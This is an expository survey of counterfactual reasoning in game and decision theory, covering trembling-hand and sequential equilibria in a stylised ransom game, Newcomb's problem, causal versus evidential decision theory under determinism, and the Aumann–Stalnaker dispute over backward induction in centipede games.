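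Selten's remedy was to suppose that players make mistakes, as if their hands trembled. Every available move then has some small probability, so play occasionally reaches every point in the game. We find the equilibria of this game with mistakes and see what they approach as the mistakes become rarer. Since the parents now sometimes refuse by accident, the reluctant kidnapper sometimes has to choose, and a plan to shoot lowers his expected payoff. He will therefore release the child except by mistake. If he shoots with probability p, the parents lose 1 + 99p on average by refusing, which is more than the ransom of 5 only when p is above 4/99, or about 4%. As the mistakes become rarer, p falls below 4/99 and the parents refuse.

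The trembling hand neatly turns the counterfactual "If the parents refused, he would release the child" into a statement about what the kidnapper does, in a slightly different game, on the rare occasions when the parents do refuse. McCarthy and Hayes had done something similar when they cut an automaton's output line and asked what happened in the altered system. The drawback is also similar. Deterministic parents who are going to pay do not refuse one time in a thousand, so the trembling hand describes a neighbouring game, and we have to decide that this game is the right one to look at.

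Selten used a different kind of irrationality in his kidnapping model of 1976. There too, as Iqbal and colleagues show, the kidnapper never does better by killing the hostage. The threat works only through the risk of a non-rational killing, which does not shrink to nothing as a tremble does. His best demand comes out as

D = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q),

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies, q is the chance that the police catch him, and a sets how dangerous a low offer is. If a is 1/4 and q is 1/2, he asks for 0.4W. This is the highest demand that the family will meet in full, and since full payment removes the risk, the outburst that makes them pay never happens either.

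### Beliefs at points nobody reaches

The reluctant kidnapper in the police example had no reason to care which kind of refusal he faced, but players often do. Suppose he loses 2 by releasing the child and 10 by shooting if the parents did nothing, as before, but 6 by releasing and only 4 by shooting if they called the police, perhaps because the child could then identify him. If he thinks the police are involved with probability m, his expected loss is 2 + 4m from releasing and 10 − 6m from shooting, so he does better to shoot if m is above 0.8.

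Normally we would find the belief m with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of some evidence by dividing the probability of both together by the probability of the evidence. But if the parents were going to pay, the evidence here, a refusal, has probability zero, so the rule gives no answer. The game theorist Igal Milchtaich explains that the difficulty arises because the belief concerns an event that should not have happened if everyone had kept to their equilibrium strategies.

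In *Sequential Equilibria* (1982), Kreps and Wilson dealt with this by making beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies together with beliefs at every information set, a set of points in the game that the player about to move can't tell apart. Every decision must be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given the beliefs held there. The beliefs must also be consistent, which means that we can get as close to them as we like by applying Bayes' rule to nearby strategies that give every move positive probability.

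Kreps and Wilson therefore keep the trembles, but use them to produce beliefs. As Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) explain in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Selten required a strategy to be a best reply while the trembles are still occurring, whereas Kreps and Wilson require this only in the limit, as the trembles vanish. The difference matters only in special games, such as some with exact ties between payoffs.

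Consistency places no restriction on m in the police example, because the parents' mistakes could be of either kind in any proportion. Suppose that calling the police doesn't affect the parents' payoffs. Then "kidnap, pay, and shoot if they refuse" is a sequential equilibrium in which the kidnapper would put m at 0.9 on meeting a refusal. "Stay home, refuse quietly, and release" is another, in which m is 0. Whether the theory predicts a kidnapping therefore depends on what the kidnapper would believe after a refusal, although he meets no refusal in either equilibrium.

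In other games, consistency seems too strict. Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, describes a game in which Players 1 and 2 are both expected to choose a, and Player 3 gets to move only if at least one of them chooses b. Her best move depends on whether one or both did. If each slips independently with probability ε, the probability of one slip is about 2ε and that of two is ε², so as ε shrinks she must become certain that only one of them deviated. Bonanno sees no compelling reason for this. When she gets to move, Player 3 could sensibly suspect that a common cause made both of them choose b. The independence assumption, harmless on the path of play, is therefore a substantive claim about how people would deviate from it.

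Kreps and Wilson also claimed that consistent beliefs are always structurally consistent, meaning roughly that at any unreached point we can trace the beliefs to some alternative strategies the players might have been following. Kreps and Ramey's *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987) showed that this is false. A belief can pass the test based on vanishing mistakes even though no single set of strategies would produce it.

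### Writing out the conditionals

In the year of Kreps and Wilson's paper, Selten and Leopold treated the "ifs" in such arguments as a subject in their own right, and drew on philosophers such as Chisholm and Lewis as well as on Nash. For the reluctant kidnapper, backward induction relies on two conditionals:

- If he took the child and the parents refused, he would release the child.
- If he took the child, the parents would refuse.

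Both begin with a move that is a mistake for him, given the reply he should expect. To work out their reply, the parents have to suppose that he has just acted against his interests but will now follow them. This is Goodman's problem about what to hold fixed, and it has at least three solutions here.

The parents could decide that the kidnapper took the child by mistake. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, identify this with backward induction and the trembling hand, which treat an unexpected move as a deviation from a sensible plan and assume that nobody expects another. The parents could instead use forward induction and look for a sensible plan that includes the kidnapping. Perhaps he took the child because he expected them to pay. In both cases he would still release the child if they refused to pay, so they refuse.

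Or they could conclude that he isn't the reluctant kidnapper. Dekel and colleagues allow for this in their own theory, in which a deviation can be a sign that the deviator wants something other than what everyone had supposed. If the kidnapping makes the parents think the chance that he would shoot is more than about 4%, they should pay. A reluctant kidnapper who foresees this will take the child, so we can no longer safely predict that he will stay home.

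It isn't obvious which reading is right when the man is in fact sitting at home. A world in which his hand slips seems closer to ours than one in which he has different desires, but people take children on purpose much more often than by accident. In trembling-hand models, the move counts as a slip by convention.

"He would release the child" is also ambiguous between what the kidnapper plans to do and what he would actually do. Battigalli and De Vito distinguish the two. They describe behaviour by a complete list of conditionals of the form "if play reached this point, this player would choose that", and they treat a player's plan as his beliefs about his own behaviour. A kidnapper may sincerely plan to shoot and yet be someone who would let the child go. His plan is a present fact about him, which a physical account could in principle describe as a fact about his brain. Whether the conditional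 is true is a separate question, and a strategy in the ordinary sense could be either the plan or the list of conditionals.

### Beliefs that play never tests

All the solutions so far are meant to specify what the players should expect at unreached points. *Self-confirming equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine 1993) drops that aim and treats an equilibrium as the outcome of learning. People play a game many times and see what their opponents do, but they never see what their opponents would have done at points that play did not reach. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs have to be correct only along the path of play, so nothing the players see contradicts them, however often the game is repeated.

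Suppose that every family pays the reluctant kidnapper, expecting him to shoot if they don't. He would in fact release the child, but the families never find this out. "Kidnap, and release if they refuse" and "pay" form a self-confirming equilibrium, though not a Nash equilibrium, since the parents would do better to refuse. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such false beliefs about untried moves "superstitions". They are stable when they make the untried move look bad. If a superstition made refusing look attractive, some family would refuse, and everyone would see how the kidnapper responds.

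With only two players, a mistake like this produces only behaviour that Nash equilibrium allows. If we change the kidnapper's move at the unreached point to "shoot", which is what the parents expect, we recover the equilibrium with the non-credible threat. In general, if each of two players holds a single belief about the other, we can replace each one's unreached moves with those the other expects without changing the path of play.

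With three players this trick can fail, because two of them may hold different beliefs about the third. Bonanno reproduces Fudenberg and Levine's example, in which Player 1 chooses a or d. If he chooses a, Player 2 chooses A or D. If Player 2 then chooses A, the game ends. If Player 1 chooses d or Player 2 chooses D, Player 3 has to choose L or R without knowing which of those moves was made.

| How the game goes | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
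|---|---|---|---|
| a, then A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d, then L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d, then R | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| a, then D, then L | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| a, then D, then R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Player 1 believes that Player 3 would choose L, while Player 2 believes that Player 3 would choose R. Player 1 then expects 0 from d, so he chooses a, which gives him 1. Player 2 expects 0 from D, so she chooses A. The game ends with each of them getting 1, and Player 3 never moves. Both have correctly predicted everything that happens, and they can keep playing this way forever while holding conflicting beliefs about Player 3.

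No Nash equilibrium leads to this play. In a Nash equilibrium, Players 1 and 2 would both be responding to the same strategy of Player 3. Suppose she chooses L with probability p. Player 1 would get 3(1 − p) from d, so he would accept a payoff of 1 only if p is at least 2/3. Player 2 would get 3p from D and would accept a payoff of 1 only if p is at most 1/3, so no value of p satisfies both conditions.

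Looking more closely at Player 3's interests would not help, because what she would do depends on whom she would blame. She would choose R if she thought Player 1 had deviated and L if she thought Player 2 had. She is also unlikely to tell the other two players what she would do. Bonanno cites Joseph Greenberg's observation that she gets her best payoff, 2, when neither of them deviates, so she would refuse to answer if asked.

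Dekel and colleagues worked out when knowledge of payoffs would end such a disagreement. They require a player's strategy to be optimal at every point that the strategy itself does not prevent play from reaching, and the other players know this when they form their beliefs. If Player 3 did better with R whoever had deviated, Players 1 and 2 would both expect R. With the payoffs in the table, they can still disagree about her move because they can disagree about whom she would blame. In the ransom game, the same requirement rules out paying the reluctant kidnapper. Taking a child does not prevent the parents from refusing to pay, so his strategy must be optimal after a refusal, and parents who know his payoffs know that he would then let the child go. Dekel and colleagues suggest that knowledge of payoffs should also make a difference in experiments. Subjects who know nothing about one another's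 payoffs may settle into any self-confirming equilibrium, while those who know them should end up only in equilibria that meet the stricter requirement.

Players 1 and 2 still have to represent actions they do not take, because each chooses on the basis of what he or she thinks would follow from choosing otherwise. But the theorist can explain their choices without knowing what Player 3 would do. Fudenberg and Levine's definition nevertheless assigns her a move, L or R, and both assignments give a self-confirming equilibrium with the same play. Bonanno asks why a solution needs to specify Player 3's move when the beliefs of Players 1 and 2 already account for everything that happens, and he later built a theory that leaves it out.

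## Counterfactuals in decision theory and the problem of determinism, 1978 to 2026

Players 1 and 2 each chose on the basis of a belief about a move that Player 3 never made. Decision theory studies the same kind of belief in a single agent, and decision theorists disagree about whether it has to be a belief in a counterfactual. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, thought that it does. A person weighing a major decision, they wrote, should ask of each act what would happen if he performed it. Their formula for the value of an action A is

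U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, O would happen) × V(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, P is the agent's degree of belief, and V(O) is how much she values O. This is the best-known version of causal decision theory. The older formula, from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is

V(A) = Σ P(O given A) × V(O),

where P(O given A) is the probability of O and A together divided by the probability of A. It measures how good the news would be that one had done A, and the theory built on it is called evidential decision theory.

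The two formulas usually agree, but they give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone, or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted your choice. If she predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it now contains $1,000,000, and otherwise it is empty. You are 99% confident that she was right, whichever you choose.

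| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment calculates the value of each choice under two formulas. On Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Gibbard and Harper's formula uses the probability q that the opaque box is full. The oracle acted yesterday, so the box would have the same contents whatever you did. Taking one box is therefore worth q × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth 1,000 more.

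Many philosophers side with Gibbard and Harper, because whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000. A friend who could see inside would tell you to take both. Evidentialists can answer that people who take one box tend to leave rich. (Functional decision theory, a later rival, also favours one box, but for a reason that involves counterfactuals about the agent's own decision procedure.)

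Jeffrey's formula contains no counterfactuals. It needs only the agent's present degrees of belief, which a physical theory could in principle describe as states of her brain. There need not be a fact about what would have happened if she had acted differently. This is close to what Shmi wanted. But the formula still assigns a value to each action the agent doesn't take, so she has to represent those actions, even if we can describe her without counterfactuals.

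### If the parents had refused

Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem only if its counterfactuals hold the past fixed, so that the oracle would have made the same prediction even if you had taken both boxes. Determinism makes it hard to hold the past fixed.

Suppose that the parents in the ransom game are deterministic agents and that they pay. It seems that if they had refused, no law of nature would have been broken and the distant past would have been the same. But the distant past and the laws together imply that they pay, so if neither would have changed, the parents would have paid even if they had refused. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, shows that this absurdity follows given one further principle, which the standard accounts accept: if two things would have been so, then whatever they together imply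 would have been so too.

On David Lewis's view, the closest worlds in which the parents refuse match ours until shortly before the decision, when a small miracle violates our laws. For example, a neuron fires that did not fire in our world. From then on, everything obeys our laws again. Lewis did not think that this gives anyone the power to break laws, because the miracle comes before the refusal and is not one of its effects.

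Dorr, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, asks what would have been true if you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence. On Lewis's view, the laws of nature would not still have been true, though it is natural to suppose that they would have been. Gallow puts the complaint more sharply, saying that if Lewis is right, a decision not to read Gallow's paper would have had profound implications for fundamental physics. Dorr therefore holds that the laws would still have been true and that the world would have been different all the way back, though perhaps only very slightly. Lewis can't object merely that we have no control over the distant past, since we have no control over the laws either.

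### Two bets

Arif Ahmed turned this dispute about how to use the word "would" into an argument about betting. In his 2010 manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie, who is certain of determinism, must either raise her hand, which commits her to Bet 1, or lower it, which commits her to Bet 2. Both bets are on the proposition P that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

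| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Jeffrey's formula gives the bets these values, so by that formula she should lower her hand. But P is about the distant past, and on Lewis's account the distant past would have been the same whichever she did. If p is her probability for P, then on Gibbard and Harper's formula Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is therefore $9 better for every value of p, although Suzie knows that anyone who takes it loses.

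Ahmed reported that everyone he had tried this on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, shares Ahmed's intuition about his other bet, on the laws, but not about this one. He suspects that the informal wording is part of why people prefer Bet 2. If P is the proposition that the past causes her to lower her hand, then P implies that she will lower it, and it is no longer clear that P is outside her control. The precise version mentions only an ancient state of the world and the actual laws, which is why Ahmed devotes so many pages to its wording.

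The problem also arises when the laws are chancy rather than deterministic. In one of Ahmed's cases, the relevant past state matches the agent's act only 20% of the time. Raising the hand then wins $3 20% of the time and loses $1 otherwise, for an average loss of 20 cents. Lowering it wins an average of 20 cents, but causal decision theory still favours raising it.

In Ahmed's bet on the laws (*Causal Decision Theory*, 2013), the agent has to say whether a deterministic theory is true. In Williamson and Sandgren's version (*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, 2021), she is a scientist with overwhelming evidence for a system of laws L, and she must endorse or deny L in the conclusion of a paper. She cares only about the truth, so writing a truth is worth 1 and writing a falsehood is worth 0. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the values are as follows:

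| How things are | Endorsing L would be worth | Denying L would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she denies it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, L is true and she endorses it. She could have denied it only through a miracle, which would have made L false and her denial correct. The second row follows from the same argument in reverse. (The last row omits some freak cases in which the two options tie.) So denying L never does worse than endorsing it. If she is 99% confident of L, denying it is worth 0.01 more than endorsing it, however likely she thinks she is to endorse it. On Jeffrey's formula, however, endorsing is worth 0.99 and denying 0.01, provided that her choice is no evidence about L.

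Dorr's account of counterfactuals gives the sensible answer in both cases. If the scientist had denied L, L would still have been true, and if Suzie had raised her hand, the past would have been different and P false. But Gallow's slightly different choice of bets raises the same problem for Dorr. You are certain that determinism is true and that the universe began in a particular state c. Bet a pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't. Bet b pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. You should obviously take a. But if you take a, then on Dorr's view the universe would have begun differently if you had taken b, and you would have won $11. If you take b, you win $1, and you would have won nothing with a. Bet b therefore looks better whichever you choose. Lewis's account has the same problem if the bets are instead on the claim that no miracle ever happens.

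### Saving causal decision theory

One response is that Suzie isn't making a decision. J. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent in such a case "cannot consistently so much as even think that both actions are open". If so, causal decision theory can't give her bad advice, because it doesn't apply to her. But as Sandgren and Williamson point out in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), the same would then hold for anyone who believes in determinism, whatever they are deciding.

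James Joyce's 2016 version avoids this. When you are deciding whether to take an umbrella, you can describe the possible states of the world as "rain" and "no rain", which leave your choice open. But Suzie's payoffs depend on what the past determines her to do, so she can't describe her situation without mentioning it, and Joyce calls her deliberation "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". It is odd, though, that she should stop facing a decision merely because money depends on what she is determined to do. Kment also shows that this approach can go badly wrong. Suppose you are nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. If you only face a genuine decision when determinism is false, you should consider only that possibility, and so bet against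 determinism to win $1, even though you are nearly certain to lose $1,000,000.

Toby Solomon thinks that determinism raises a more general problem for causal decision theory than a few strange bets. In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Solomon (2021) considers combinations such as "the past and the true laws imply that I take one box, and I take both". No possible world fits that description, so we can't assign it a value. But the reasoning that favours two boxes in Newcomb's problem gives it some probability, and a sum that includes an undefined value is itself undefined. Pruss (2010) had made a similar point in *Causal decision theory and determinism*. We would like to compare the values of two actions given the true state of the world, but under determinism only one of them is compatible with that state. Solomon sees three ways out, each with a drawback. We can assume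 that our choices are never predetermined, whatever the evidence. We can give up the general argument for two boxes. Or we can let impossible outcomes count, which leads to the wrong answers in Ahmed's cases.

Sandgren and Williamson try to avoid all three problems by ignoring some counterfactuals. P may be true, in which case Suzie would win $10 if she took Bet 1. But she is certain that this win would violate the actual laws, so it gives her no reason to bet. Their theory deletes such outcomes, adjusts the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one, and then applies the causal formula. This leaves Suzie with a certain loss of $1 from Bet 1 and a certain gain of $1 from Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem the theory deletes nothing, so it still recommends taking both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it can recommend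 two boxes in every version of the problem.

Kment objects that the deletion is too easy to get around. Suppose somebody tossed a coin yesterday with a 40% chance of landing heads. If Suzie raises her hand, she wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Whichever she does, she could win or lose without violating the laws of nature, so there is nothing to delete, and the theory favours raising her hand. But she knows that P is false if she raises it, so her real chance of winning is 40% if she raises it and 60% if she lowers it.

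The deletion rule also fails to fix the bet on the laws, so Williamson and Sandgren proposed a separate remedy. They suggested that the closest world in which the scientist denies L may be an impossible one, where she denies L even though the past and the laws imply that she endorses it. L is still true there, so her denial is false, as it should be. To limit the impossibilities, they treat a world as further from ours the more of them it contains.

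Gallow prefers to change the logic of counterfactuals. On his account, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and the beginning of the universe would have been the same. To keep both claims, he has to abandon the principle that if certain claims would have been true, anything that follows from them would have been true too. This protects causal decision theory from Ahmed's bets, but it makes counterfactuals much less useful for drawing conclusions. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz was not convinced by the account.

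In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden thinks that decision theory should rely on counterfactuals rather than causation. In Kment's example, you and Mary each have a button that will make the world better, and you are certain that she will press hers tonight. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway, so you have no reason to press it. Hedden thinks that counterfactuals give the right verdict in cases like this, and under determinism too. He accepts that either the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted differently, although you can't cause either to be different. This makes the counterfactual dependence less alarming, but Ahmed's bets require only that dependence.

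Kment combines the two theories. On his view, an agent should hold fixed everything that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each action on the assumption that it is compatible with these facts. Suzie's raising her hand is compatible with them only if P is false, so raising it is worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1. Kment's theory reduces to Jeffrey's formula when the agent is certain that the past determines her choice, and to Gibbard and Harper's when she is certain that it doesn't.

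Kment's theory therefore has a strange consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If you think that the past gave your choice a probability of 99.99%, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. If you become certain that the past settled your choice, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that the change is less surprising once we see why it happens. While some chance remains, the past is compatible with both actions, and supposing that it is compatible with one of them gives you no evidence about the box. Once you are certain of determinism, the same supposition implies that you take that action, and so that the oracle probably predicted it. This explains the change, but a very large difference in value still depends on whether an agent is certain or almost certain of a claim in physics.

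Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that no theory that evaluates actions by supposing that one performs them can recommend both endorsing well-supported laws and taking two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs are tied to those laws. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that laws are a kind of predictor, and that in causal decision theory the value of an option can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose it. Fusco uses these points to reject an assumption in Elga's proof about how a causal decision theorist must reason in the two problems. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, tries to avoid the conflict by appealing to the way counterfactuals depend on context.

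### An action with probability zero

Ahmed's bets favour Jeffrey's formula, but the formula gives no value for an action that the agent is certain she will not take, because the action's probability is then zero. Bayes' rule likewise gave the kidnapper no answer after a refusal that he was certain would not come. Gibbard and Harper's formula still gives a value, because an agent can be confident of what would happen if she jumped off a cliff while being certain that she won't. An evidentialist therefore seems to need counterfactuals for exactly the actions that a well-informed deterministic agent knows she won't take.

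The usual answer is that the formula applies to the agent's beliefs while she is still deciding. Ahmed notes that before Suzie knows what she will do, she gives some probability to each hand movement. Even Sobel, who thought she could not regard both actions as open, agreed that she can't be sure which one is open until she is sure what she is going to do. Once she is certain, she has no decision left to make, and we can explain her choice by the probabilities she had beforehand. This seems right for most human decisions, but it doesn't help an agent that works out what it will do before it has finished comparing its options.

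Another answer is to treat P(O given A) as basic, as Karl Popper did, so that it can have a value even when A has probability zero. But then the agent's other probabilities no longer determine it. She needs separate beliefs about what to expect on a supposition she is sure is false, and these begin to look a lot like beliefs in counterfactuals.

We could also insist that every action keep some tiny probability, like Selten's trembles. The formula then always gives an answer, but the answer may depend on whatever strange circumstances would lead the agent to take an improbable action. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz imagines Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or by chauffeured limousine for £2,000. Jack would take the limousine only if he were immensely rich, which is no reason to take it. An evidentialist can say that Jack already knows his bank balance, so taking the limousine would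 tell him nothing new about it. But he may not know whether he has a brain tumour, and if nothing else would make him hire a limousine, then hiring one is evidence that he does, though nobody thinks he should take the bus for that reason.

### Choices that come from nowhere

Schwarz uses Jack to illustrate a more general puzzle. When we evaluate an option, we consider what it would lead to and ignore what would have led to it, as if the choice had no cause. But choices do have causes; Jack, for example, takes the bus because he knows how much money he has.

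Schwarz explains why a designer might nonetheless build an agent that thinks like this. His example is a robot with a wire from its processor to its left arm. A signal in the wire usually raises the arm, but if the robot is standing next to a wall, the arm presses against the wall instead. The robot may not know whether it can raise its arm, so the designer should not list "raise the left arm" as one of its options. Schwarz would give it a basic command, X₂, that activates the wire, and let it learn from experience what tends to follow from X₂ in different conditions. The robot can then choose X₂ without being certain that its arm will go up.

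The robot's database should contain nothing about what causes X₂. If the robot believed that the past would have been better had it chosen X₂, it might choose X₂ for that reason, although it can't change the past. Doubts about whether X₂ is available wouldn't help it much either. If it suspected that something would stop it from choosing X₂, it could at most try to choose X₂, and then the same doubt would arise about trying. So it makes sense to build the robot to treat all its commands as available and as having effects but no causes. Schwarz suspects that evolution built us roughly this way.

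McCarthy and Hayes cut an automaton's output line to say what it could do. Schwarz's robot does something similar to itself every time it makes a decision, and its assumptions about its own choices are false. When it chooses X₂, its processor sends a signal for ordinary physical reasons, and no uncaused event takes place. A physical theory can explain why the robot reasons as it does without treating any of its choices as uncaused. Schwarz suspects that the only accurate alternative would be to represent agents as physical systems, which would be much harder to work with, and he doesn't know how we could use it in our own deliberation.

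## The dispute over backward induction, 1995 to 2004

Schwarz's robot can safely ignore the causes of its own choices, but the other players in a game can't ignore them. If Ann makes a move that Bob was sure she would not make, he needs some idea of why she made it before he can predict her next one. Backward induction works out what Ann should do from what Bob would do after such a move. It therefore depends on what Bob would think after a move that, according to the theory, Ann never makes.

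Joseph Halpern's talk *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* describes a discussion in which Robert Aumann and Robert Stalnaker stated opposite theorems. According to Aumann's, players in a game of perfect information will reach the backward induction outcome if it is common knowledge that all of them are substantively rational. According to Stalnaker's, they may not. The two men were apparently using the same definitions, and both had correct proofs. (In a game of perfect information, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.)

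Aumann gives his proof in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1994), which appeared in a journal in 1995. He models what players know with a set of states, each of which assigns every player a strategy. As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, a player knows which group of states contains the actual one, but not which state in the group it is. Each player always knows his own strategy. A player is rational at a point in the game if he knows of no other strategy that would give him a higher payoff from that point on. He is substantively rational if this holds at every point where he might have to move, including points he knows play will never reach. Material rationality is weaker because it requires this only at the points that play reaches.

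Suppose that the reluctant kidnapper in the ransom game takes the child, that he would shoot if the parents refused to pay, and that they pay. He is materially rational, because the only choice he actually faces is whether to take the child, and doing so brings him 5. But he is not substantively rational, because shooting would be a mistake if they refused. All of this could be common knowledge, and the parents would still pay. Common knowledge of material rationality therefore does not guarantee the backward induction outcome, in which he stays home because the parents would refuse.

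Aumann held that "one really cannot discuss rationality, or indeed decision making, without substantive conditionals and counterfactuals" (quoted in Bonanno, *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*). Like Wentworth in 2019, he thought that anyone making a choice has to consider the options they won't take and, in a game, how the other players would respond to those options.

### A short centipede game

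The usual test case is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns, and at each turn the player can stop the game or go on. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives payoffs for versions of any length. With three turns, they are as follows:

| How the game goes | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 1 |
| Ann goes on, Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
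| Ann and Bob go on, Ann stops | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

At her second turn, Ann would get 4 by stopping and 3 by going on, so if she is substantively rational, she would stop. Bob knows this, so at his turn he would expect 3 from going on, and he would stop to get 4. Ann knows that too, so she expects only 1 from going on at her first turn, and she stops at once with 2. Both players would have done better if they had each gone on once. Longer versions of the game require more layers of knowledge about knowledge, and common knowledge provides as many as are needed.

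But suppose Ann does go on at her first turn. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, ask what Bob should think of her in a game of this kind. She may have made a mistake, or she may have doubted that he would reason as the theory predicts. In either case, rationality was not common knowledge. Yet when we predicted that Bob would stop, we assumed he would still regard Ann as rational.

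Suppose instead that he takes her for someone who tends to go on. If he thinks she will do so again with probability p, going on is worth 3 + 3p to him, which is more than 4 if p is above 1/3. He would then go on, and Ann could stop at her second turn and collect 4. If she can foresee this, going on at the start is rational for her rather than a mistake.

Binmore had questioned backward induction in 1987, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. He later wrote that most people now seemed to accept his claim that rational players would not necessarily stick to it after somebody had deviated from it. Some theorists went further. In their survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul report that some papers concluded that common knowledge of rationality is problematic or even inconsistent in games like this, and others that the standard models are incomplete.

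Aumann thought the objection was unsound, and in 1998 he found a way to avoid it in the centipede game. Suppose the players start with common knowledge only that they will choose rationally at the turns play actually reaches. If the last turn that play could then reach were Ann's second, she would stop there. Bob would have known this when he went on, so he would have chosen 3 when he could have had 4. If the last turn were Bob's, he would stop there, and Ann would have chosen 1 when she could have had 2. Play must therefore end at Ann's first turn. This proof doesn't assume that anyone would be rational at a turn play never reaches, but Aumann points out that the players must still consider what might happen at such turns.

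Ann's bluff fails under this assumption because knowledge in these models is never false. If Bob knows at the start that she will choose rationally wherever play goes, he still knows it after watching her continue.

The proof judges each choice by what the player knows when he makes it. Aumann shows why this matters with an example in which Bob's strategy is to go on. At the start, Bob is unsure whether Ann will go on and then stop, or stop at once although she would have gone on at her second turn. In the second case, going on would be the right choice for Bob, but he never gets a turn. So at the start he doesn't know that his strategy is a mistake, and if we judge him by what he knows at that point, play can continue until Ann's second turn. But once Ann has gone on at her first turn, Bob knows that she will stop at her next, so he should stop first.

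### What Bob would think

The argument for backward induction in the centipede game does not need the disputed counterfactuals, so a counterexample to Aumann's theorem has to come from another game. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern (2000) traced the disagreement to the definition of substantive rationality. Aumann and Stalnaker both require that a player would be rational at each point if play reached it, but they interpret this "would" differently.

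His example, which Pacuit and Roy work through, has the same three turns as the short centipede. If Ann stops at her first turn, both players get 2. If Bob stops, both get 1, and if Ann stops at her second turn, both get 0. If nobody stops, both get 3. Backward induction therefore tells everyone to go on. The model has five states:

| State | Ann's first turn | Bob's turn | Ann's second turn | States Bob considers possible |
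|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | stop | stop | go on | w1 |
| w2 | go on | stop | go on | w2, w3 |
| w3 | go on | stop | stop | w2, w3 |
| w4 | go on | go on | go on | w4 |
| w5 | go on | go on | stop | w5 |

Ann always knows which state she is in. Suppose the actual state is w1, so she stops at once and both players get 2. Bob also knows the state is w1, so it is common knowledge that he would stop at his turn and that Ann would go on at her second turn. Is Bob substantively rational, given that he would stop?

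| | Aumann's reading | Stalnaker's reading |
|---|---|---|
| State in which we judge Bob's choice | w1, the actual state | w2, the closest state in which he gets a turn |
| What he thinks Ann would do at her second turn | go on | go on or stop |
| His payoff from stopping | 1 | 1 |
| His payoff from going on | 3 | 3 or 0 |
| Is stopping rational? | No | Yes |
| Is substantive rationality common knowledge in w1? | No | Yes |

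On Stalnaker's reading, Ann is rational too. She knows that Bob would stop, so she takes 2 at the start rather than continue and get 1. The closest state in which she gets a second turn is w4, where she continues and gets 3. The players are therefore rational at every point, and this is common knowledge, but they don't reach the backward induction outcome. On Aumann's reading, w1 is not a counterexample, because Bob would be making a mistake if he stopped.

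Bob is rational here only in the weak sense that he doesn't know that continuing would be better. To maximise his expected payoff, he would stop only if he thought there was at least a two-thirds chance that Ann would stop next. But Stalnaker's reading allows him to think so after a surprise.

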